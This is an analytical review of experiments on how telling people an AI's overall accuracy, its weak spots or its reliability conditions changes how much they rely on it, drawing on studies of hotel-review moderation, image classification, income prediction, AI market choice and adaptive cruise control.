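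The task was also unusually favourable to warnings. In the third experiment, people working alone classified about 97% of the first 60 samples correctly, compared with the AI's 83%. The best strategy was to ignore the AI, so trusting it less in general did no harm. If the warning prompted people to look closely at a sample, they could see the right answer and tell good advice from bad without knowing where the AI failed. The hotel moderator can't do this, because looking harder at a review doesn't reveal whether its author stayed at the hotel. The same scepticism would lower the accuracy of someone who is less accurate than the AI.

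Vicente and Matute acknowledge this risk, citing a 2024 study by Gaba and colleagues in which people who read an explicit warning about bias were less likely to trust a model that was fair. Warnings can have too little effect, too. Vicente and Matute also cite a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which participants followed an AI's incorrect advice even after the researchers explained its limitations and possible sources of error.

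### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"

Vicente and Matute found no significant difference between giving the error rate and giving the accuracy when they compared the two directly (p = 0.997). They recommend giving the error rate because, in the same block of trials, only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than people with no figure, but that isn't evidence that the two wordings differ.

Their result therefore conflicts less than it seems to with two earlier studies by Kim and Song (2020 and 2023), which Vicente and Matute describe. Kim and Song compared "20% error rate", "80% accuracy" and no figure. People who saw either figure reported less trust and accepted fewer of the AI's suggestions than people who saw none, and the two wordings had similar effects. However, Lacson and colleagues found in 2005 that the wording did influence how people used an aid for spotting a letter among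 other letters. Developers lose nothing by writing "wrong on 20% of cases" instead of giving the accuracy, but this evidence suggests the change would have little effect.

At the end of the first experiment, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The true figure was 16.7%, which the researchers had rounded to 20% in the instructions. People who had read "80% correct" gave an average estimate of 35%, and people who had read "20% wrong" gave 27%. The uninformed group came closest, at 22%, but made the most errors on the affected samples, following the AI when it was wrong despite having a good idea of how often it failed.

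### Figures that contradict people's expectations

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, varied both the quality of the AI and whether people knew how good it was. Their 545 participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants picked the contestant they believed, then saw an AI's choice and could switch to it. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

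Each participant judged five transcripts. The researchers chose them so that the AI was right on one, two or three, an accuracy of 20%, 40% or 60%. About half the participants learned this figure before they decided whether to switch.

| AI's accuracy | Did participants know it? | Right before advice | Switched to the AI's answer | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
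| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy switched answers about equally often whether it was good or bad. With the worst AI, switching significantly lowered their accuracy, from 30.1% on their own to 25.5%. People who knew that the AI was right only 20% of the time switched less, and their accuracy hardly changed. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe this as a recovery.

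However, the two groups finished at almost the same accuracy. The informed group's accuracy didn't fall, but it had started about five points lower, before anyone in the group learned about the AI. The other group had more right answers to lose by switching to a bad AI's answers, so the difference in starting points may exaggerate the benefit of disclosure. The results for the AI with 40% accuracy are better evidence because the two groups that used it started at similar levels. The informed group finished significantly higher, at 44.0% against 37.5%.

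Disclosing the AI's accuracy made no difference to reliance on the best version, which was 60% accurate, because people already expected about that accuracy. Participants who weren't told the accuracy expected the AI to be right on about three transcripts out of five, regardless of which version they had used. Those who were told it was only 20% or 40% accurate found it was worse than they had expected and relied on it less.

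Even with the best AI, both groups used it too little. They would have been right 60% of the time if they had always taken its answer, but they were right only 46% to 48% of the time. On average, they were about 60% confident in their own guesses but right on only about 37% of them. Someone who thinks they are right 60% of the time has no reason to prefer an AI that is also right 60% of the time.

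### Stated and observed accuracy

*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) describes the results of the best-known early experiments on this question, by Yin and colleagues (2019). Participants predicted, with an AI's help, whether someone would want to see a date again. People who saw no accuracy figure ended up agreeing with the AI on about 75% of decisions, and they switched to its answer 30% of the time when they had disagreed at first. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% did not change this behaviour, and stating 90% or 95% raised agreement only to about 80%.

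Midway through, participants also learned how accurate the AI had been on the cases they had already seen, which cancelled out the effect of the stated figure. This implies that disclosing an overall figure influences people most before they have experience of their own, or where they never find out which outputs were wrong.

He and colleagues suspected that people underuse accurate AIs because they don't fully understand what a percentage means. They tested this with 281 people who decided whether to approve loan applications. For each of ten cases, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also read that the AI was 75% accurate. A third read this figure and an analogy comparing the AI's reliability to the accuracy of a five-day weather forecast, the effectiveness of the AstraZeneca covid vaccine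 or the punctuality of French trains.

Neither the accuracy figure nor the analogies significantly changed how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. People were right on 54% of cases without the figure, 55% with it, and 48% with both the figure and an analogy, a significant difference across the three groups (p = 0.003). Participants who knew more about the subject of their analogy found it more useful, but they didn't rely on the AI any differently. Skill with numbers made no significant difference either.

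He and colleagues suggest that the analogies may have drawn attention to the risk of following the AI. One participant, for example, wrote that weather forecasts are wrong most of the time. But people in that group didn't agree with the AI significantly less often, so the fall in accuracy is still hard to explain. A second study showed 248 people analogies from three different subjects each and also found no improvement in reliance.

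The AI was right on seven of the ten loan cases, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%. Participants averaged 52%. Their errors were split almost evenly between following the AI when it was wrong and rejecting it when it was right. More reliance would have raised scores overall, but it would also have led people to follow more of the AI's wrong answers. An overall accuracy figure can reduce both kinds of error at once only if people can tell which of their own answers are weak.

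He and colleagues conclude that people overestimated their own ability at the task. In a pilot, 20 people working without the AI averaged only 43% accuracy. The researchers didn't measure how accurate participants believed themselves to be, so this is an inference, but participants' inflated confidence in the lie-detection study makes it plausible. If it is right, explaining the AI's accuracy more clearly wouldn't correct people's overestimate of their own. A developer could instead give both figures, for example, "The AI is right on 75% of these applications, while people working alone are right on 43%."

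Across these studies, an accuracy figure seems to have changed reliance mainly when it was far from what people assumed. Figures of 20% and 40% lowered reliance, figures of 90% and 95% raised it slightly, and most of those between 60% and 80% had little effect. Kim and Song's studies are an exception. An 80% figure lowered acceptance in them, possibly because participants expected the AI to be nearly perfect.

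### Figures that are wrong

Developers sometimes overstate or understate an AI's accuracy. *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information*, a study in *Human Factors*, tested how this affects people's use of an automated aid. Participants worked on two tasks at once with an aid that was 75% reliable. The researchers told different groups it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, and tracked their use of it over two days in one experiment and four days in another.

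At first, people believed the figure they had read. After the first day, the estimates of those who had read 90% no longer differed from the aid's real reliability, but those who had read 60% kept underestimating it until the end of both experiments. Even so, the groups used the aid in much the same way, and their use generally stayed level or rose with experience.

Understating reliability therefore distorted people's beliefs for longer than overstating it did, but neither changed their behaviour much. This may reassure developers whose users will work with a system for days and see how it performs. But it offers little evidence about people who use an AI only once or never learn which of its answers were wrong, because they have no way to correct a mistaken figure.

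An accuracy figure from the developer's test can also be wrong for the user's work. An AI that is right on 90% of test cases may do much worse on cases unlike those in its training data, so someone who compares several AIs by their test results may choose a bad one.

### Choosing between systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, recreated this problem in a simulated market. Their 330 participants made 30 decisions, ten each about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each decision they could give their own answer or delegate to one of ten AI systems, and earned 30 coins if the answer was correct. They learned after each decision whether it was right, but ten new systems then replaced the old ones, so they couldn't find a good system and stay with it.

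Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15%. Every system had an accuracy score from outside tests, which was either about 65% or about 90%. It also had a data quality score, either high or low, which represented how well it would handle new cases. All the good systems scored high on both. All the bad ones had low data quality, but a third of them had the high accuracy score.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the version of the market. Some participants saw no scores and others saw only accuracy scores. A further group saw both scores, but only in the market with nine bad systems.

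Every system with a low accuracy score was bad, so people who saw the scores could rule those systems out. How much this helped depended on how many of the remaining systems were good. With three bad systems in the market, eight systems had a high score, and seven of those were good. Delegating to one of the eight at random would give the right answer about 81% of the time (7/8 × 90% + 1/8 × 15%). With nine bad systems, only four had a high score, and three of those were bad.

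| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a system picked at random is right | Chance that a system with a high accuracy score is right | Decisions people delegated, with or without accuracy scores | Extra right answers per ten decisions from seeing accuracy scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Accuracy scores improved results in the first two markets because people picked better systems. The scores didn't significantly change how often people delegated. This is the clearest evidence that an overall figure can be useful, and it comes from a choice between systems, which people can compare by overall accuracy.

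People were much worse at deciding whether to delegate at all. Erlei and colleagues assumed, from earlier studies of the same tasks, that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. On that basis, anyone who could see the accuracy scores should have delegated every decision in the first two markets and none in the third, but delegation varied far less across the markets. Participants who saw no scores also learned little from 30 rounds of feedback. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many.

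### Complete or actionable disclosure

The group that saw both scores faced the worst market but could identify its one good system with certainty. Nearly all of them should have delegated every decision to it, but they delegated 57.7%. Erlei and colleagues calculate that this cost them 147 coins on average, or about five right answers out of 30. Judging by the totals, people were right on only about half of the decisions they kept, where the AI would have been right on 90%.

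Erlei and colleagues suggest several reasons, including overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI. Their experiment can't separate these reasons, but it shows that people can underuse a good system even when the disclosure is perfectly informative.

They also argue that disclosures should aim to be actionable rather than complete. They support this by pointing out that people who saw only accuracy scores in the market with three bad systems did about as well as people who saw both scores in the market with nine. But the groups differed in more than the information they saw, because the first had seven good systems to choose from and the second had only one.

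The fair comparison is within the market with nine bad systems, where people did better with fuller disclosure. With accuracy scores alone, they earned 8.0 more coins per ten decisions than with no scores, which was not statistically significant. With both scores, they earned 91.4 more, or about three more right answers. Only 30 people saw both scores, but the difference is large and statistically clear. Nobody tested both scores in the market with three bad systems. The second score would have had less to add there, because a system with a high accuracy score was already right 81% of the time and a good one was right 90% of the time.

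The experiment doesn't show that long disclosures work, either, because "full" disclosure meant two short scores for each system, not the pages of documentation that Erlei and colleagues worry will overwhelm users. The data quality score alone would have identified the good systems, since every good system had high data quality and every bad one had low. That score is as short as the accuracy score, and in the worst market it would have been far more useful. Erlei and colleagues are right that a disclosure should be easy to act on, but their results support choosing the most informative fact over just giving fewer facts.

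## Naming the conditions under which the AI does badly

A hotel moderator who learns that the AI does badly on short reviews may override it on those reviews, or may stop trusting it altogether. Cabrera and colleagues tested this in the experiments behind the hotel example, comparing people who knew only an AI's overall accuracy with people who also learned where it was weak.

### An AI with two weak spots

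The researchers recruited 225 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one of three tasks: classifying hotel reviews as real or fake, satellite images into ten kinds of scene, or photographs of birds into ten species. Within each task, a third of the workers had no AI. Another third saw an AI's answers and read at the start that it was 90% accurate. The rest received the same answers and accuracy figure, plus descriptions of where the AI performed poorly. Each group had 25 people before the researchers excluded a few for inattention or extremely low scores.

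Each participant labelled 30 items. The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could set how often it failed and on which kinds of items. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items (95%), 2 of 5 items from one weak group (40%) and 1 of 5 from another (20%).

| Task | AI right on 40% | AI right on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
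| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

Each description was a single sentence giving either the AI's accuracy on items of that type or how often it confused the two classes. The description appeared only next to each of the ten affected items, so people didn't have to remember or recognise the AI's weak spots.

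A developer could easily copy this for hotel reviews, because software can count words and exclamation marks. The image tasks are harder to copy because the groups depended on what the picture really showed, information a working system wouldn't have. It would have to use the AI's answer instead and show the description whenever the AI named one of the two woodpeckers.

The stated accuracy of 90% was also wrong. The AI was right on 22 of the 30 items, or 73%. Cabrera and colleagues explain that the task would have been too long if the AI had been 90% accurate overall but very weak on two groups of items. They argue that the overstatement shouldn't affect the comparison, because both groups of participants who used the AI saw the same figure.

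That is only partly convincing. Seven of the AI's eight errors fell on items with a description, so people who saw the descriptions were warned about nearly every failure. People who didn't see them had a supposedly 90% accurate AI that was wrong more than a quarter of the time, and they had no hint about where it would fail. Any benefit from the descriptions could therefore come partly from making up for a misleading overall accuracy figure.

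### Better than no AI, but not clearly better than an overall figure

The table lists every statistically significant difference in accuracy. "Figure only" stands for people who had the AI and its overall accuracy but no descriptions.

| Task | All 30 items | The 20 ordinary items | The weak groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Descriptions beat no AI | Descriptions and figure only both beat no AI | None |
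| Satellite images | None | Descriptions and figure only both beat no AI | None |
| Birds | Descriptions beat no AI | Descriptions and figure only both beat no AI | On woodpeckers, descriptions and no AI both beat figure only |

People with descriptions outscored people without AI by about 14 points on reviews (95% confidence interval 6 to 22) and by about 8 points on birds (0 to 16, p = 0.048). The figure-only group didn't significantly beat people without AI on either task. However, the two groups with the AI didn't differ significantly from each other in overall accuracy on any task, so these results don't establish that the descriptions made the difference.

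The small groups are part of the reason the experiment didn't detect a difference. The confidence intervals extend about 8 points in each direction, so the descriptions would have had to raise accuracy by roughly 8 points compared with the overall figure. A gain of four or five points would easily justify adding one sentence to a screen, and these results neither show nor rule out a gain of that size.

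On reviews, people without AI were right about 56% of the time, which puts the group with descriptions near 70%. That group would have reached 73% by accepting every AI label. Birds were the only task where people with descriptions did better than both the AI and people working alone.

### Correcting errors in the named groups

Cabrera and colleagues expected descriptions to help mainly by prompting people to override the AI in the groups where it did badly. This clearly happened only with the woodpeckers. People without AI could tell the two species apart fairly well, but people who saw the AI's answers without a description did significantly worse because they accepted its mistakes. The description removed this disadvantage, but there is no evidence that it helped people do better than those working without AI.

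The wording probably helped, because someone who reads that the AI confuses two species and then sees it answer "red-bellied woodpecker" has a good idea of the likely right answer and can check it against the photograph.

The descriptions made no significant difference on wrens. The AI made three errors per person there instead of four, and people may also have found the two wrens harder to tell apart. On satellite images, people working alone were right about 90% of the time, and those with the AI spotted its errors without prompting, so a description could add little.

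On reviews, by contrast, people were right only 56% of the time on their own, slightly better than a coin toss. The descriptions gave them good reason to doubt the AI's label but no way to tell whether the author had stayed at the hotel. Reversing the label would have made them right on 60% of the short reviews, barely better than their own judgement. It would have helped on reviews full of exclamation marks, but people didn't do it often enough to raise their accuracy significantly.

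### Three principles for writing descriptions

Cabrera and colleagues designed their descriptions to be actionable, simple and significant. An actionable description helps people decide whether to override the AI and what to answer instead. A simple one is short and easy to remember. This principle draws on Bansal and colleagues' finding that people learn simple error boundaries more easily, and on Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' finding that people who saw more detail about a model were worse at noticing its errors. A significant description covers behaviour that is common or has serious consequences, which keeps the number of alerts down.

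The descriptions of reviews were simple, but they met only half of the first principle, because they gave people a reason to override the AI without helping them find the right answer. Cabrera and colleagues give examples of descriptions that would do both. One is that an image-captioning system often describes mountain climbing as skiing, so a user who sees a caption about skiing knows to check for mountain climbing.

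The moderator's disclosure could improve in the same way. Suppose most of the AI's errors on short reviews are real reviews that it labels fake. The disclosure could then change from "The AI is right on only 40% of reviews under 50 words" to "The AI often labels real reviews under 50 words as fake". The new version is about as long, but it also shows the moderator which labels to doubt and what to change them to.

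The experiments didn't test the principles directly. Every description was short and covered a severe weakness, so the experiments couldn't show whether longer descriptions or ones about trivial weaknesses would work less well. The evidence for simplicity and significance comes from the earlier studies. The evidence for actionability is better, since the descriptions worked where they pointed to an alternative that people could check. But people were also better at some of the tasks than others, which could also explain the difference.

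### Relying more on the AI elsewhere

Descriptions might also help with cases they don't mention. The AI was right on 95% of the ordinary items, so people's accuracy on those items is a fair measure of how often they followed it. Compared with people without AI, the figure-only group was about 14 points more accurate on ordinary reviews, and the group with descriptions was about 21 points more accurate. On ordinary satellite images, the differences were about 5 and 6 points, respectively.

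Cabrera and colleagues call this increase in reliance the more consistent of the two effects. They report a difference in the same direction between the two groups with the AI in all three tasks, but it was not statistically significant in any of them. They did establish that people with an AI, with or without descriptions, did better on ordinary items than people without one. Greater reliance elsewhere is therefore plausible, but this experiment was too small to confirm it.

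Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI seems more dependable when its errors fall into a few predictable groups. The way they showed the descriptions may also have made the AI seem more dependable. Every affected item carried a warning, so people could take the absence of one as a sign that the AI was right. That inference was justified in their study, because the AI made only one error outside the named groups. It would be less safe with the language models that Stringham and colleagues examined, because the teachable weaknesses covered only 11% to 38% of the models' errors on maths problems.

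People with descriptions became more accurate over the session, by about 0.6 points per item on reviews and 0.3 on birds, or 18 and 9 points from the first item to the last. The other groups showed no significant trend. On reviews, both groups with the AI started at about the same level, so people seem to have needed practice to use the descriptions well. On birds and satellite images, people with descriptions started ahead. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and an upward trend in one group doesn't prove that its trend differed from the others'. Still, the result suggests that a test over the first few items could miss much of a disclosure's effect.

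One of Cabrera and colleagues' participants, who was given no descriptions, noticed that the AI usually got the broad kind of bird right and that its mistakes were between close relatives. This one rule covers both the wrens and the woodpeckers, and it would also apply to similar pairs the researchers hadn't included. A developer with several narrow failure conditions should check whether one broader description covers them all.

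### Accuracy on similar cases

Cabrera and colleagues chose in advance the groups of cases where the AI did badly, while Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, trained a second model to find such groups. Their 272 participants decided whether a person in California earned more or less than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and weekly working hours. The AI that helped them was right on 80% of new cases.

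To build the second model, the researchers labeled the AI's prediction for every record in its training data as right or wrong. They balanced the number of records with each label, then trained a decision tree to predict the labels. A decision tree sorts cases using a series of yes-or-no questions, so cases with the same answers end up in the same group. The researchers disclosed the AI's accuracy within the relevant group. A participant might read that the AI predicted someone earned under $80,000, that it was 80% accurate overall and that it was 82.5% accurate for similar individuals.

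The tree was not very good at predicting whether the AI was right. Its accuracy was 66%, compared with the 50% that guessing would give on evenly balanced data. One possible reason is that the tree was trained on the AI's errors on its own training data, where the AI was right 90% of the time. Errors on those records may differ from errors on new ones, so developers using this method should train the tree on cases outside the AI's training data.

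The tree also had 517 nodes and was up to ten questions deep, which made it too complicated to put into words. The researchers considered showing participants the path through the tree but decided it would overwhelm them. Participants therefore never learned what the "similar individuals" had in common. They saw a number that changed from case to case, which makes this disclosure closer to case-level confidence than to a named condition. They could not learn a rule from it to apply to new cases without the software.

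Each participant did 10 practice cases and 40 real ones, and found out after each whether they were right. One group worked without AI. The other four groups all saw the AI's answer. One of them saw only the answer, and the other three also saw either the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence in that answer, or its accuracy for similar individuals. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on 8 of the 40. For half of these errors, the confidence and the accuracy for similar individuals were both below 80%, a warning that the AI might be wrong. For the other half, both were misleadingly high.

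The table shows the mean scores. The last three columns give the odds of following the AI, relative to people who saw only its answer. An asterisk marks values that don't differ significantly from 1.

| What people saw | Mean score | AI right | AI wrong and flagged | AI wrong and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38* | 1.31* |
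| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Answer and accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Suppose someone who sees only the AI's answers follows the AI in 80% of cases, or odds of 4 to 1. If also shown the AI's accuracy for similar individuals, the same person would follow it in about 90% of cases where it was right, 69% where it was wrong and flagged, and 88% where it was wrong and not flagged.

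The overall accuracy figure was the same for every case, so it raised reliance by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. Figures that varied from case to case helped people judge when to rely on the AI. People followed fewer of the AI's errors when the figure was low, but more when it was misleadingly high. These effects largely cancelled out, and neither of the varying figures significantly reduced overall reliance on the AI's wrong answers. The higher scores came mostly from people following the AI more often when it was right.

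People who saw the AI's confidence figures or its accuracy for similar individuals scored significantly higher than people without AI. However, Behzad and colleagues collected data from the group without AI separately, so people weren't randomly assigned to it, and a test of all five groups together falls just short of significance. Among the randomly assigned groups, people who saw the accuracy for similar individuals beat those who saw only the AI's answers by 2.5 points, or one more right answer in 40. With about 55 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance. An experiment would need about 200 per group to detect it reliably.

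Showing people the AI's accuracy for similar individuals also didn't clearly work better than showing just its confidence. The average score was one point lower. Behzad and colleagues believe the accuracy information helped people calibrate their trust slightly better, because they followed fewer of the AI's errors, but those differences weren't significant either.

The experiment was unlikely to show that one figure worked clearly better than the other, because the researchers picked cases on which the two were both above 80% or both below it. Whenever one gave a warning, the other did too, so the experiment compared two ways of presenting much the same signal. It didn't test whether a tree can find errors that the AI makes with high confidence, which would be the main reason to build one.

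Participants' opinions of the AI didn't match their behaviour. The four groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted it to give useful suggestions or thought it knew its own limitations. Cabrera and colleagues had found the same for ratings of trust, helpfulness and willingness to use the AI again. In both studies, a developer who relied only on a questionnaire would have concluded that the disclosures had no effect.

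### Explaining why an AI makes mistakes

A disclosure can also give the reason for a weakness, and this seems to affect trust more strongly. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which university students judged whether slides of military terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its opinion. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the aid didn't deserve them.

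*Evaluating the effects of enhanced autonomy transparency on trust*, by Luo, Du and Yang, quotes the explanation that the aid reported a soldier when it detected shapes that people often take, and that other things, such as shading from a tree, sometimes take similar shapes. This comes close to naming a failure condition, because a student could have used it to look again at a shadow whenever the aid reported a soldier. But the explanation didn't include how often the aid made this mistake, so it would have fit an aid that was nearly always right as well as one that was often wrong.

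An explanation like this makes each error look understandable. That is useful if the aid is good and people would otherwise give up on it after a few mistakes, but it also gives people a reason to excuse the errors of a poor aid. The moderator might read, "The AI can mislabel short reviews because they contain few words to analyse." This is reasonable and possibly true, but the moderator couldn't tell from it that the AI is wrong on most short reviews. Adding the 40% figure would make that much harder to miss.

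It is less certain whether an accuracy figure would have prevented the unwarranted trust. Trust ratings didn't rise when Cabrera and colleagues or Behzad and colleagues gave people accuracy figures without reasons, but they used different tasks and aids. A direct test would give some people the reason, some the figure and some both.

### Telling operators that reliability depends on context

People who supervise automation that works almost all the time tend to miss its rare failures. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told operators how the automation's reliability depended on context. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes their task as a flight simulation in which people managed fuel, tracked a target and monitored the aircraft's systems, with automated help for the monitoring.

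Operators with this information detected significantly more failures when the automation was constantly and highly reliable, the situation in which people usually detect them poorly. Bagheri and Jamieson attribute the improvement to a better division of attention, which seemed to come from a better understanding of the automation. They compared these operators with people in earlier experiments who had received no information about reliability. They didn't assign people at random, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

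Later accounts of this experiment are less favourable. Luo and colleagues write that the information benefited neither trust nor performance, and Schuler also reports no improvement in performance. The disagreement may be about which results count. Bagheri and Jamieson claim a benefit for detecting failures under one kind of automation, which could be real even if overall performance didn't improve. Their own report is the better guide to what they found, but one comparison of this kind is weak evidence for disclosing this information.

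The form of the information may also have limited its value. According to Luo and colleagues, operators read that the automation's hit rate, the share of real faults it catches, was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". Operators can't apply this rate directly, because they know only whether the automation has reacted, not whether there is a real fault.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 checks involve a fault, and the automation catches 26 of them and never gives a false alarm. Its hit rate is just 52%. But of the 974 checks on which it stays silent, only 24 involve a fault, so an operator who sees no alarm faces about a 1 in 40 chance of a fault. Both figures are correct, but the second is the one that operator needs. Researchers call figures like it predictive values, because they give the chance that a particular output is right.

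Luo and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Du, Huang and Yang in which 60 people watched for threats with an imperfect detector while doing a second task. Participants relied on the detector more appropriately, and performed better, when they knew its predictive values or its overall accuracy than when they knew its hit rate and correct rejection rate, even though those two rates are more detailed than overall accuracy.

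Schuler describes a similar result from a 2009 study by Wang and colleagues, in which participants used an aid to decide whether targets were friends or enemies. The aid was always right when it identified a friend, but it was unreliable when it answered "unknown", because the target could be a friend, an enemy or neutral. People who knew the predictive value of the aid's answers relied on it more appropriately than people who didn't.

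Developers shouldn't leave users to work out predictive values. Schuler cites a 1998 study in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors to work out the chance that a patient with a positive test had the disease. The doctors were right in 10% of cases when they had the necessary figures as probabilities and in 46% when they had the same information as counts of patients, so most answers were wrong even with counts. A disclosure should state the result, for example, "Of every 40 times the system stays silent, it misses a fault about once."

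### What the direct comparisons support

These experiments give little evidence that people who learn of one weakness in an AI lose trust in it everywhere. Cabrera and colleagues' participants followed the AI on ordinary items at least as often when they had descriptions of the groups of items it handled badly. Behzad and colleagues' participants followed it more often when it was right if they had been told about its weaknesses. In Dzindolet and colleagues' studies, the danger was too much trust. Whether more detail would overload people remains open, because participants in the first two experiments saw at most one sentence or two figures at a time.

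The evidence that detailed information helps people is stronger for particular conditions than for overall accuracy. Neither Cabrera and colleagues nor Behzad and colleagues showed that people with detailed information were more accurate overall than people who had the same AI and an overall figure. Mozannar and colleagues did find a gain over a card of accuracy figures, but only on one of their two tasks, and practice with feedback may explain much of it. A developer who replaces an overall figure with information about specific conditions should expect total accuracy to change by a few points at most, and possibly not at all.

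An overall score can hide an important benefit, though. Woodpeckers made up only 5 of the 30 items in the bird task, so a large improvement on them barely changed the overall score. If the woodpeckers had been tumours that an AI often confuses with harmless growths, that improvement alone would have justified the disclosure. The conditions most worth naming are therefore those where mistakes do serious harm and users can work out the right answer once they have a reason to look. The disclosure should include how often the AI is wrong under those conditions and, where possible, which answer it tends to miss.

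## Omitted, irrelevant and outdated conditions

Researchers who test condition-specific disclosures usually know where the AI fails, because they built in its weaknesses or chose the cases themselves, but a developer knows less. The hotel moderator's disclosure might list short reviews but omit a worse problem with translated ones. It might also list a weakness that appeared only by chance in a small test, or one that last month's update fixed. Even an accurate warning might change how people use parts of the system it doesn't mention.

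### Three descriptions of the same cruise control

Some of the most useful evidence on wrong lists comes from driving. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) studied adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so drivers sometimes have to take over. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, covers the same experiment and a follow-up on real roads.

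The researchers chose 51 people from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups of 17. One group read a correct description of the system and its limitations. Another read an idealised description that left out the problems. The third read about additional problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway with the same system three times within six weeks.

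During each drive, participants also worked on a visual task unrelated to driving. Drivers who expect trouble should put less effort into this task, so their pace on it showed how alert they were to a coming problem.

| What drivers had read | Trust and acceptance over the three drives | Alertness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct description | Rose steadily | Slowed down on the side task when a problem situation arose |
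| Problems left out | Fell steadily and did not recover | Slowed down only after meeting a problem once |
| False problems added | Started lower, then rose | Became less alert to the false problems by the second drive |

All three groups ended up with similar ideas of how the system worked, close to those of the correctly informed drivers. Drivers given the idealised description therefore corrected their understanding through experience, but only after the system had surprised them, and on a real road that first surprise could cause a crash.

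The correctly informed drivers met the same failures, yet their trust grew, which suggests that the surprise lowered trust, rather than the failures themselves. The delay before uninformed drivers became alert probably matters more for safety than their later trust ratings. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that users' reactions when the system failed depended on their mental models of it, but not on their trust in it.

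### Conditions that make no difference

In the simulator, the false problems lowered trust only at first, and drivers gradually dropped them from their mental models. The thesis concludes that developers should give more information rather than less.

That advice depends on feedback. A driver who has read that the cruise control works poorly in some situation can see it work well there and stop worrying, but the moderator never finds out which labels were wrong. If the disclosure mistakenly names reviews posted at weekends, the moderator will override correct labels without discovering the mistake, and the extra errors could continue for as long as the warning stays on the screen.

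People can also forget conditions that are real. In the follow-up study, 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. They did most of their learning on the first drive, and their trust levelled off after the fifth, or about three and a half hours of driving. But limitations they hadn't encountered tended to disappear from their mental models, even though the manual was correct.

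Drivers can't easily tell a rare problem from one that doesn't exist, because both look the same on an ordinary trip. The drivers who most need a disclosure about a rare but dangerous condition are therefore likely to forget it. The thesis recommends reminding drivers of such limitations from time to time. Because people may forget, a test in which they never encounter a disclosed condition can't show whether they would remember it when it mattered.

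### Incomplete information in more automated cars

Later studies used cars that do more of the driving. *The Impact of a Priori Information on Drivers’ Mental Models* (2024) describes a simulator study with 45 drivers. Their car combined partial automation, which the driver must supervise constantly, with conditional automation, which lets the driver do other things until the car signals them to take over. One group read about every requirement for switching the system on and every limitation they would meet during a 30-minute drive, while the other group read about only a third of these.

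The incomplete group needed the whole drive to reach the understanding that the complete group had before setting off. Complete information also supported drivers' reliance on the system, but it did not affect how quickly or how well they took over control. This may be because a driver who gets a request to take over doesn't have to recognise the failure condition unaided. If so, a complete list is most useful where the system fails without giving any signal, as the AI does when it mislabels a hotel review.

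*The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that a malfunction in highly automated driving temporarily lowered drivers' trust, but that information given beforehand prevented the drop. Advance notice of a fault also protected trust in the cruise-control experiment. A developer who leaves out a limitation for fear of putting people off may therefore lose more trust later than the omission preserved.

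### Do people read unlisted cases as safe?

An incomplete list of an AI's weaknesses might make people rely on it more in the cases the list omits. A moderator who has read only that the AI is less reliable on short reviews might assume that it handles everything else well, and follow it on translated reviews more readily than a moderator who has read nothing.

This is still mostly an inference. A direct test would compare how people with a partial list and people with no list handle a failure that the list leaves out. Neither driving experiment had a group without any description. People in both experiments were less prepared for problems they hadn't read about, but they might have been just as unprepared with no information at all.

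Two earlier results make the inference plausible. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, descriptions may have raised reliance outside the groups they named. In Behzad and colleagues' study, misleadingly high figures led participants to follow more of the AI's errors. But participants in the second study saw a reassuring number next to the wrong answer. A condition missing from a list is a weaker signal, and readers may not notice it.

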